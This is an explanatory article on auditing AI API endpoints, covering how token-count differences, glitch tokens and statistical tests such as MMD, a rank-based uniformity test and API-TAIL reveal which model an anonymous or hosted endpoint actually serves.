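The message's token count cancels, so the difference must be the same for every message, whatever its length or language. With two different tokenizers, T_A(u) and T_B(u) don't cancel, and the difference usually varies from text to text.

For Ox Alpha, the difference from both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 was 75 on every text in a set of 20. After the announcement, Xi repeated four of the texts on GLM-5.3-Flash and compared the results with the stored counts:

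| Text | Ox Alpha, 23 August | GLM-5.3-Flash, 27 August | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question in Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short question in English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long text in Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long text in English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

The counts were the same on OpenRouter and on Z.ai's own endpoint. The extra 75 tokens are probably the hidden instructions that came with the Ox Alpha name, or most of them.

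### Three false matches on short questions

Short texts can make unrelated tokenizers look identical. Common words are often single tokens whatever the tokenizer, and a sentence of ten words leaves little room for disagreement. Xi found three models from other developers that seemed to match Ox Alpha on short questions:

| Model compared with Ox Alpha | Difference on short questions | Difference on the full set |
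|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

Xi required exactly the same difference on every text, which left only two of the five models, both GLM. This requirement also excluded three more candidates, from the Ernie, MiMo and Qwen lines. If Xi had tested only short questions and allowed a spread of two tokens, all five models would have passed.

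That makes six correct rejections out of six, which is a small sample. If the true false positive rate were 39%, all six would still be rejected about one time in 20. The "long" texts were only around 120 tokens, including whatever the endpoint added. Longer and more varied texts would be a harder test and would cost almost nothing, since Xi's whole audit took about 100 requests and 10,000 tokens, worth a few cents at the list price.

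In a separate run of 16 texts, one text didn't fit the pattern. Ox Alpha reported 105 tokens for it the first time and 20 the next, while the candidates reported 30 each time. The difference was therefore the usual 75 on the first reading and −10 on the second. Xi discarded the text under a rule that excludes any text for which the target's own counts are unstable. The rule is reasonable, but a tester has to set it in advance, or it becomes an easy way to remove awkward results.

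The same comparison can reveal a change of model over time. In a simulation, Xi switched an endpoint from GLM-5.3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini without changing its label. The differences from a GLM-5.3 reference, which had been zero on all five texts, then ranged from −7 to 23.

### What a constant difference leaves open

The derivation assumes that the tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way and that the operator reports the counts honestly. The hidden text must also have a fixed length, which it won't if the operator inserts retrieved documents or notes about the user. It must end in a clear separator, too. If it ended in "sun" and the message began with "flower", the tokenizer might join them into one token, and the total might not equal the sum of their separate counts.

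When the difference varies, the tokenizers differ or at least one of these assumptions is false. A tester can't tell which from the counts alone.

A constant difference doesn't strictly prove that the tokenizers are the same. Two tokenizers might differ only on Thai or emoji, for example, and a set of English and Chinese texts would never reveal it. Pony Alpha was nearly such a case, because only one of davedean's 17 strings showed that its tokenizer differed from GLM-4's.

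More texts make a coincidence less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much. The matches aren't independent, so multiplying together the chances of a match on each of 20 texts would give too small a number. As Xi points out, different tokenizers often learn the same common word pieces, so a pair that agrees on one text is more likely to agree on the next.

Even a proven match identifies only the tokenizer. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash are different models, but all gave the same 75. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes large differences between Flash and GLM-5.2. Flash has 320 billion parameters, with 18 billion active at a time, compared with 744 billion and 40 billion for GLM-5.2. It also uses a different attention mechanism and can process images. These differences don't affect how the tokenizer splits a sentence.

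### What the testers predicted

By 23 August, Xi's data supported two correct conclusions about Ox Alpha. The token counts were evidence that it belonged to Z.ai's GLM family, and the catalogue settings were evidence that it came from the GLM-5.3 line.

Xi didn't predict the Flash variant. The video input in the listing was a clue, since GLM-5.3 had none, but at the time it could just as well have been a mistake. Davis's measurements made it much more likely that the video input was real. Even so, 李's article said the evidence pointed to Z.ai's next multimodal flagship, but Ox Alpha turned out to be the cheap, light version.

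The line was also the less certain of Xi's two conclusions. Another community tester, Shrey, sent more than 600 requests and concluded from the model's knowledge of recent events that it came from the original GLM-5. Xi takes the announcement as evidence that settings identified the model better than knowledge questions did. But "GLM-5.3-Flash" is partly a marketing name for a model with a new architecture, so matching the name doesn't quite show where the weights came from.

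Nobody can fully verify that Xi's analysis came before the announcement. The measurement files are dated before it, but researchers can alter the dates on their own files, and Xi didn't publish a prediction. Xi now recommends posting a cryptographic hash of the prediction on a public site that records the time. The hash is a short code that anyone can later check against the full document.

I wouldn't be too worried about the dates, since Davis had publicly named Z.ai two days earlier.

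The more serious limitation is that the main clue, the constant 75, was already public when Xi measured it. The case confirms that the clue was sound, but it is weak evidence that the protocol would work on a model whose maker nobody has guessed. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* adds that Z.ai often live-tested unreleased models, so it was an obvious candidate from the start.

### Ten earlier anonymous releases

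Xi also compared the settings in the launch listings of ten earlier anonymous models, whose makers are now known, with the official settings. Seven matched, and none of the ten suggested the wrong developer. Two listings gave 1,048,576 tokens, 0.1% more than the 1,047,576 of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The last model, Polaris Alpha, was listed with 262,144 tokens, whereas GPT-5.1 has 400,000.

These cases support the claim that anonymous listings are usually truthful. As Xi acknowledges, they don't show that a tester could start from a listing and find the right model, because Xi knew the answer each time and most of the listings had partly disclosed it. At first only one of seven cases matched, because Xi was using the specifications of newer models. Xi then switched to launch-day specifications, which raised the matches to five of seven, and three more cases brought the sample to ten. The switch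 makes sense, but Xi made it after seeing the results.

Big Pickle, an anonymous model on the coding service OpenCode Zen, is harder to identify. Xi couldn't get usable token counts for it, and the only other evidence was its limit of 200,000 tokens, which fits GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Xi recorded those two as the best guess, with low to medium confidence. The dates cast doubt on this guess, because Big Pickle appeared in November 2025 and GLM-5 was still an anonymous preview in February 2026. Either the operator has since changed the model behind the name, or Big Pickle began as a very early version, or the guess is wrong. Big Pickle was still anonymous in late August 2026.

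Xi declined to name a developer for another model, Aurora, because its limit of 128,000 tokens was too common to mean anything.

### A stricter test on 24 pairs of endpoints

In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether token counts can be used to determine if two models belong to the same family. Chen chose 24 pairs of endpoints, with half the pairs from the same family and half from different families, then used 12 pairs to develop the test and held out the other 12. Each endpoint received 30 texts, including code, emoji, web addresses and mixed scripts, in three separate runs.

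Chen's score is more forgiving than Xi's rule:

score = texts with the most common difference / texts with valid counts from both endpoints.

If 27 of 30 texts differ by 75 tokens and three differ by 74, the score is 0.9. Xi's rule would reject the pair.

On the development pairs, the score completely separated same-family pairs, which averaged between 0.79 and 1, from different-family pairs, which averaged between 0.27 and 0.53. Chen set the threshold at 0.725 and froze it before looking at the holdout.

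The holdout results were much worse. Only six of the 12 pairs could be scored, because rate limits blocked some requests, Gemini endpoints returned answers without token counts, and no host met the account's data policy for one pair. Of those six, the test correctly rejected both different-family pairs but recognised only two of the four same-family pairs. Counting the unscored pairs, it was right on four of 12. With only four same-family pairs scored, the true recognition rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%.

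The two pairs it missed were Qwen3.8 Flash with Qwen3.8 27B, and two dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. Earlier versions of the two DeepSeek models had passed in development with 0.79, the lowest same-family score. Chen lists possible causes, such as a changed tokenizer, different hidden text or a different host, but the experiment couldn't separate them.

Hosts or hidden text could plausibly explain at least some of the trouble, because one Qwen3 pair's score varied from 0.67 to 1 between runs, and a tokenizer doesn't normally change between runs. But developers do change tokenizers within a model family. Willison (2026) noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 has a different tokenizer from Opus 4.6.

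Chen's results are compatible with Xi's. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash scored a perfect 1 in development, as the Ox Alpha case would predict. But only three of the six same-family development pairs scored 1, so Xi's rule would have missed the other three unless discarding unstable texts had made them match. A tester can therefore treat a match across many varied texts as good evidence of a shared tokenizer, but a mismatch is poor evidence that two models are unrelated.

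### Glitch tokens

The main practical weakness of token counts is that the operator may not provide them, as with Big Pickle and the Gemini endpoints. Glitch tokens could help in such cases because their effects appear in the answer itself. A glitch token is an entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary that the model saw rarely or never during training, and it can make the model behave strangely. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) is named after the best-known example, SolidGoldMagikarp.

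Glitch tokens arise because building the tokenizer and training the model are separate steps. Developers commonly build a tokenizer by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often. Suppose the text used for this step includes a forum where one username appears thousands of times, so the username becomes a single token. If the developer then leaves the forum out of the training data, the model never learns what the token means and may produce an unrelated word when a user asks it to repeat the username.

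In principle, a tester could collect such strings for each candidate model and see which ones confuse the product. This might distinguish two models that share a tokenizer but had different training data, which token counts can't do.

The published work is mostly about finding glitch tokens, though, not using them to identify hidden models. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) found one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a Chinese phrase that users had already reported, by analysing the weights that score each possible next token. The method doesn't require running the model, but it does require the weights, so a tester would have to search for a closed model's glitch tokens by trial and error. Without measured error rates, a strange answer to one of these strings is a reason to investigate a candidate further, but not enough to name it.

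## Llama endpoints: testing whether an API serves the model it names

Meta lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models, and many companies run them on their own machines and sell access through API endpoints. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 of these endpoints with Meta's weights in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave measurably different answers.

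Newer methods still use their test as a baseline, although an honest change of configuration can also make an endpoint fail it.

### Comparing two sets of answers

The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a local copy of the named model, collecting several answers to each prompt from both. The tester then uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same output distribution, meaning the same probability for each possible answer. Unlike LLMmap, this method doesn't need a trained classifier or a list of candidate models, and testers can use prompts from their own work.

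To measure how far apart the two sets are, Gao and colleagues use a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It depends on a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two answers are:

MMD = average similarity of two reference answers + average similarity of two endpoint answers − 2 × average similarity of a reference answer and an endpoint answer.

(Some textbooks call this the squared MMD.) If both sources have the same output distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

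Suppose a model answers only "heads" or "tails", and an exact-match kernel assigns 1 to a pair of identical answers and 0 otherwise. The reference answers "heads" with probability 0.9 and the endpoint does so with probability 0.5.

- Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
- Two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
- A reference answer and an endpoint answer match with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50.

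The MMD is therefore 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. Adding up the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities gives the same result: 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

An exact-match kernel is nearly useless for long answers, because even the same model rarely writes the same 50 tokens twice. Gao and colleagues instead use a kernel, based on Hamming distance, that counts the positions where two answers have the same token or character. For example, "The cat sat" and "The cat ran" match at nine of 11 characters, counting spaces.

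With this kernel, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences in probability at every position, which is the heads-or-tails calculation repeated along the whole answer. It can therefore be zero for two models that give different answers. If one model writes "AA" or "BB", each half the time, and another writes "AB" or "BA", each half the time, they have the same probabilities at both positions. This doesn't seem to matter much for real models, since the Hamming kernel did better than the alternatives in almost every experiment.

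### How large a difference has to be

Two samples from the same model also differ by chance, so the tester needs a threshold. One way to get it is to draw both samples from the reference, calculate the MMD, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these runs in which the MMD is at least as large as the tested endpoint's. As with KBF, a p-value below a set limit, such as 0.05, counts as a difference.

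The alternative is a permutation test, which needs no extra answers. The tester pools the two samples, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, then repeats the split and calculation many times.

Suppose the reference gives nine heads in ten answers and the endpoint gives five. A random split of these 20 answers produces a gap at least this large about 14% of the time, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. With the same proportions in twice as many answers, 18 heads in 20 from the reference and 10 in 20 from the endpoint, the figure falls to about 1.4%, which is significant.

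### Distortions the test can detect

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on distortions they had introduced themselves. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, generating up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across five models and several kinds of distortion.

The distortions included 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and a watermark. Power varied a lot between models:

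| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | Watermarked version | Unchanged model (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

The test also detected fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. After Llama-3 8B had trained on 1,000 examples just once, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. An operator therefore can't easily confine the effects of fine-tuning to one subject.

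Detecting a different model was even easier. Across 13 models, power was 100% for nearly every pair, although the tester could compare only characters because the models had different tokenizers. The exceptions were pairs within the Llama family, where power fell as low as 53%.

### The 2024 audit of 31 endpoints

The commercial audit covered four Llama models served by nine companies in July and August 2024. Hosts commonly run models at 16-bit precision, so Gao and colleagues compared each endpoint with both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit copy. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both at the 1% level. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repeats rejected it.

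Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity each failed on all four models, Groq on two and Fireworks on one, for a total of 11 failures. Azure, Deepinfra, Together, Replicate and Anyscale had none. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no host saw the research before publication.

The exact number of endpoints that differed is a little uncertain. Amazon's Llama-3 70B failed in 58% of repeats and Replicate's in 48%, so only Amazon's exceeded the 50% limit. In a separate analysis of the same two endpoints, Amazon's figure was only 32%. It is safer to say that about a third of the endpoints differed.

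Passing the audit was also weaker evidence for the small models. The audit always detected 4-bit copies but almost never detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, so a host could have served that 8-bit copy and passed.

Some differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its answers were unusually repetitive, which suggests a lower temperature or some other restriction on sampling. Lower temperatures don't normally make a model much worse at coding, though, and Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B solved only 6% of a set of coding problems, compared with 67% for the full-precision weights, so sampling probably wasn't the whole explanation. Fireworks' copy of Llama-3.1 8B also failed the audit, but it solved 68% of the problems. A customer who only cares about quality therefore needs to check how good the answers are as well as the p-value.

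Each audit cost less than $1, and researchers have since used the test on relays.

### Newer checks of hosts

These results are more than two years old, and Anyscale withdrew its endpoints before the audit was finished. More recent checks often come from developers who want to know how well other companies run their models.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host of its Kimi K2 models and compares the results with those from the official API. The requests involve tool calls, structured messages a model writes to make another program do something, such as search a database. The verifier measures whether the hosted model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one, and whether its calls follow the required format.

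In the tests of 15 November 2025, every call from the official K2-0905 endpoint had the right format, compared with about 72% or 73% of calls from the hosts Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Together. SGLang, a free program for running models, also scored 73% with the same weights, so the four hosts were most likely running ordinary software without the extra component that Moonshot AI recommends for enforcing the format.

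Nebius's 51% agreement with the official endpoint on when to call a tool is harder to explain this way. Moonshot considered anything above 80% acceptable. The low agreement still doesn't prove that Nebius served another model, because serving software alone can cause large differences. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running K2 on vLLM, another free serving program, and initially getting results very different from the official ones.

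Moonshot replaced this verifier with a broader one when it released Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the poor scores users had reported came from incorrect sampling settings. The new verifier first checks those settings, then tests image reading, long mathematical answers, tool use and programming. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it suits hosts and developers more than ordinary customers.

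*Forty Questions* (2026) describes a much cheaper audit, which covered 96 OpenRouter endpoints for $7.20. One of its tests compares each host with the other hosts of the same model on the same day. The tester doesn't need a local copy of the model, but if most hosts change the model in the same way, a host serving the unchanged model will look like the outlier.

### The rank-based uniformity test

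Repeated prompts are a weakness of the MMD test, because an operator who notices the same message arriving ten times can send it to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once. It works as follows:

1. The tester picks 100 ordinary user messages and gets one answer to each from the endpoint.
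2. A local copy of the advertised model answers each message 100 times.
3. The local copy scores every answer, including the endpoint's. At each position it sorts all possible tokens from most to least likely and finds the rank of the token in the answer. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer that always uses the most likely token scores zero, and unexpected words raise the score.
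4. For each message, the tester finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores:

r = (local scores below the endpoint's + U × local scores equal to it) / 100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

If the endpoint runs the advertised model in the same configuration, its answer is effectively another sample from the local copy. It is equally likely to take any rank, so the 100 values of r should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint often gives answers that are unlikely under the advertised model, too many values will be close to 1.

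The last step is a Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how uneven the values are. With n messages and the values sorted from smallest to largest, it calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

For 100 messages, the sorted values should be near 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on. The tester rejects the endpoint if ω² is above the value that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time.

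Each audit takes 100 paid answers from the endpoint and 10,000 from a local copy of the model, so the tester needs a GPU and the model's weights. That rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT. The audit doesn't need log-probabilities from the endpoint, because the tester does all the scoring with the local copy.

Zhu and colleagues allowed each test 100 paid answers and varied the share of requests that a substitute model answered, from none to all. The figures below are each test's power averaged over that range, so a test that always detected substitution, whatever the rate, would score close to 1.

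| What the operator served | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.892 to 0.895 | 0.766 to 0.802 |

The rank-based test was better than the MMD test in most cases, including fine-tuning and swaps between different models. The MMD test was slightly better on 4-bit Gemma when the prompts were programming tasks. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization.

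On live endpoints, the MMD test rejected Hugging Face's copy of Mistral-7B in every trial, while the rank-based test rejected it in only 19%. The API was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one place to the left, so almost nothing lined up with the reference. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

### Honest reasons for a different answer

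A missing space is easy to fix, but other legitimate differences come from how hosts run models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) states more generally that a consistency test based only on answers can't distinguish a substituted model from retrieval, tools or some other change in the serving software.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the MMD test detected a change in temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 at least 97% of the time, even though the weights were the same. They requested temperature 1 from every commercial endpoint, but hosts don't always apply the requested setting.

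Hidden system prompts have a similar effect. *AgentProv* (2026) applied the MMD test to nine OpenRouter endpoints. Token counts indicated that five of them had added text to the prompt, and the test rejected all five. Outsiders don't know whether those five models were genuine, but a hidden prompt is enough to explain the rejections. Hidden prompts are less of a concern for the 2024 audit, because Gao and colleagues checked that their prompts had the same token counts on the APIs as on their local copies.

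Testers also disagree about which changes should count as a failure. Zhu and colleagues consider it useful to detect the wrong temperature, since a customer who sets the temperature expects the host to use it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which deals mainly with mixed traffic, ignores temperature because changing it doesn't save the operator money. *Token Arena* (2026) penalises hosts for undisclosed changes, but not for quantization they advertise in the product's name.

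All of these are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. Someone accusing a provider of fraud needs a test that tolerates honest variation, while a researcher trying to reproduce an experiment may want to know about every difference, whatever the cause.

### API-TAIL: testing against many honest configurations

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test for the first purpose. It checks whether any honest configuration of the advertised model could plausibly have produced the endpoint's answers. This is a composite null hypothesis, because "honest" covers many distributions. Gao and colleagues had already used a small version of it with their two precision levels.

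API-TAIL relies on the fact that the two kinds of change affect a batch of answers differently. A higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat less probable under the advertised model. If an operator sends 10% of requests to another model, most answers stay normal and a few become very improbable.

The first step is to score each answer using a local copy of the advertised model. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.7 for a token with probability 0.5 and 6.9 for one with probability 0.001. The score for a whole answer is

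z = sum of (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(sum of the variances of surprisal),

where the sums run over all the tokens. The expected value and the variance are those for text that the advertised model writes itself. An unlikely word therefore raises z more where the model was almost certain of the next token than where it had many good options.

In the second step, API-TAIL accounts for temperature by recalculating the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and picking the one at which they add up to nearly zero. This removes most of any shift shared by the whole batch, including much of the effect of other settings.

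The third step counts the answers whose z is still above 3. To decide how many is too many, Mei and colleagues ran the advertised model locally in 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, precisions, limits on unlikely tokens and penalties on repeated words, and one default system prompt. For each configuration, they found the count that only 5% of audits exceeded, then used the largest of these counts as the threshold.

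In one set-up the threshold was seven atypical answers out of 200. With 10% substitution, about 20 answers come from the other model, and roughly eight of them have to look atypical to trigger an alarm. With 5% substitution, about eight out of ten would have to. The test is therefore weak at detecting low rates of substitution unless the substitute writes quite differently.

### API-TAIL's error rates

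Mei and colleagues tested 26 OpenRouter endpoints that appeared to serve the model they named, either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, using short answers of up to 30 tokens and ordinary answers of up to 400. The highest false positive rate for any endpoint was 6.9%, and most rates were below 1%.

They simulated substitution by mixing real answers from other models with local answers from the advertised one. The power with 200 requests was as follows:

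| Advertised model | Substitute | Answers | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Ordinary | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | Ordinary | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, independent host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, independent host | Ordinary | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 7% |
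| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Ordinary | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The MMD and rank-based tests had zero power against 10% substitution when Mei and colleagues set their thresholds by the same rule on short answers. Both tests are very sensitive to temperature, so a threshold high enough to tolerate every temperature an honest provider might use is also too high to detect small amounts of substitution. API-TAIL also fell to zero power in three of the four set-ups when Mei and colleagues removed the temperature step.

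The MMD comparison used only two answers per prompt, far fewer than the test's designers recommend, but a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt also gave zero. These results don't show that the older tests fail at their original purpose, detecting any difference from one known configuration.

API-TAIL's weakest result is on Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the advertised model. It usually detected 10% substitution in ordinary answers when an independent host served Qwen3.6-27B, but never when the developer did. API-TAIL may therefore have been partly detecting the independent host's settings rather than the older weights. An operator who substitutes the previous version and configures it well would be hard to catch this way.

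Hidden system prompts also remain a problem. Mei and colleagues' main group of 26 endpoints excludes those that openly add their own prompt. API-TAIL flagged one of the excluded endpoints in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with ordinary ones. The honest configurations include only one default prompt, which evidently doesn't cover every prompt a host might write.

API-TAIL would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits if its configurations had not included repetition penalties. Mei and colleagues included them because an earlier study of theirs had found that this endpoint applied one. Another tester might not know that, and the guarantee of at most 5% false positives covers only configurations that the tester has thought of. The only evidence that the 26 endpoints were honest was their documentation and a short check of their settings.

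Within these limits, the low false positive rate makes a positive result more trustworthy. Suppose 5% of endpoints substitute another model on 10% of requests, and the test detects 69% of those endpoints. If it also flags 0.2% of honest endpoints, the worst rate for ordinary Qwen answers, about 95% of the endpoints it flags would be substituting models. At the 6.9% rate of the worst Gemma endpoint, fewer than half would be, even if the test detected every substituting endpoint. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API fees and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU.

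### Identifying the hardware

Even with the same weights and settings, different hardware can produce slightly different numbers, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of the steps affects the rounding. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using whole-number rounding. Adding 100.4 and 0.4 gives 101 after rounding, and adding 0.5 then gives 102. Adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 1, and adding that to 100.4 gives 101. Different GPUs and their software do such steps in different orders, billions of times per answer.

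Zhang and colleagues asked a model for random words and trained a classifier on the exact digits of the log-probabilities it returned. When they knew which model was running, the classifier distinguished 18 combinations of GPU, number format and software with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. All of its errors were among combinations that used FP16 rather than BF16, the other 16-bit format.

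The method did much worse on models it hadn't seen in training. For those, it only had to identify which of four number formats was in use, and its accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. It also couldn't distinguish some similar GPUs, and the digits changed with the number of requests the server processed together. A customer who pays for a known open model on a particular GPU might be able to check the hardware this way if the host returns log-probabilities, but the method is much less reliable for a closed model.

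## A survey of 165 models by single-token answers

A survey from July 2026 tested whether models could be recognised by their one-word answers to trivial requests, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". It covered 165 models on OpenRouter and took about 326,000 requests, but cost less than $35 because most answers were one token long. A one-token answer carries much less information than the longer answers used to test Llama endpoints, but a tester can afford to collect far more one-token answers.

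### Why a random number gives a model away

Language models are bad at choosing at random. Across 30 requests for a number, GPT-4o mostly chose 42, 37 or 57, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. These biases probably come from the training text, the later training on human preferences and the way the tokenizer splits the possible answers.

One answer is often weak evidence. Suppose model A always answers 42 and model B does so 40% of the time. An answer of 37 would rule out A, but a single 42 is only 2.5 times as likely from A as from B. Ten 42s in a row are 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, times as likely from A.

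The survey used ten tasks in four languages, for a total of 40 questions. A model's most common answer to a question made up a median of 71% of its answers. The survey left out models that always reason before answering, because reasoning can change which answer a model gives.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

To compare two models, the survey used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. It is based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is:

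H(P) = −(sum over all answers of p × log₂ p).

The median entropy in the survey was 1 bit across all the tasks, the same as a fair coin flip. A uniformly random number from 1 to 100 has 6.6 bits.

If M is the average of the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2.

Averaging two identical sets changes nothing, so the divergence is zero. If the two models never give the same answer, it is 1 bit.

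In the heads-or-tails example, one model answers "heads" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. Their average probabilities are 0.7 for "heads" and 0.3 for "tails".

- H(P), for 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.469 bits.
- H(Q), for 0.5 and 0.5, is 1 bit.
- H(M), for 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.881 bits.

The divergence is 0.881 − (0.469 + 1) / 2, or about 0.147 bits. The distance between two models is the average divergence over all the questions they share.

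### The equal error rate

To measure how much a model differs from itself by chance, the survey split each model's answers into two halves, with about 15 answers per question in each, and compared the halves. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves from the same model and 0.463 between different models.

To verify a claim, a tester needs a cut-off between these values. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts wrong ones.

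With all 40 questions it was 7.3%, so about 12 of the 165 models failed a comparison with themselves. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%. Fewer questions gave higher error rates:

| Questions | Queries, at 15 per question | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

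At the survey's average price, screening 1,000 endpoints with 120 queries each would cost less than $13. But if 5% of them were dishonest, the test would flag about 45 dishonest endpoints and about 101 honest ones, so only 31% of the flagged endpoints would be dishonest. Using all 40 questions would raise this to 40%. That's good enough for choosing which endpoints to investigate, but not for publishing a list of dishonest ones.

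For a single endpoint that the tester already gave a 50% chance of substitution, failing the 40-question test raises that chance to about 93%.

Real audits will probably do worse than this. In the survey, both halves of a model's answers came from the same mix of providers, whereas an auditor usually compares one company's endpoint with another's. When the reference came from a different provider, the chance that a genuine pair was closer than a wrong pair fell from 97% to 88%. Most of the wrong pairs were also unrelated models, while a dishonest operator might substitute a cheaper model from the same family.

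*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* uses similar questions but calculates a p-value for each audit, so the tester can choose the false positive rate in advance. It asks for choices from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, tests each question separately and merges the results with the Cauchy combination test. For k questions with equal weights, the formulas are

T = average of tan((0.5 − pᵢ) × π), and combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π.

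A very clear difference on one question is enough to trigger an alarm. If four questions give p-values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005. An audit takes five questions and 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. However, the p-value only accounts for chance, and for some models even a minor change of settings made the test reject the right model.

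### From verification to naming the model

The survey was less successful at identification. Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbour gave the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

*Forty Questions* did much better with one answer to each of 40 questions, such as "Name a smell". It identified the exact model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. The main improvement was the scoring. On a slightly smaller set of questions, the new score was correct in 92% of cases. Jensen–Shannon divergence was correct in 65%, because one answer per question is too little to estimate a distribution.

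The new score asks how likely each model was to give the observed answers. For every answer, it adds

log((times the model gave this answer before + 0.1) / (answers on file + 0.1 × V)),

where V is the number of different answers that all the models gave to the question, plus one. Suppose there are eight answers on file for each model and V is 20. A model that said "petrichor" six times gets a probability of 0.61 for that word, and a model that never said it gets 0.01. The 0.1 stops one unexpected word from ruling out the right model completely.

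The method correctly named all ten models in a blind test on another host, using nearly all of its 96 questions. Adding a system prompt reduced accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

### Palmyra X5 and Qwen3

The AI company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model. In the survey, Palmyra X5's distance from Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was 0.141, almost exactly the median distance between two halves of a single model's answers.

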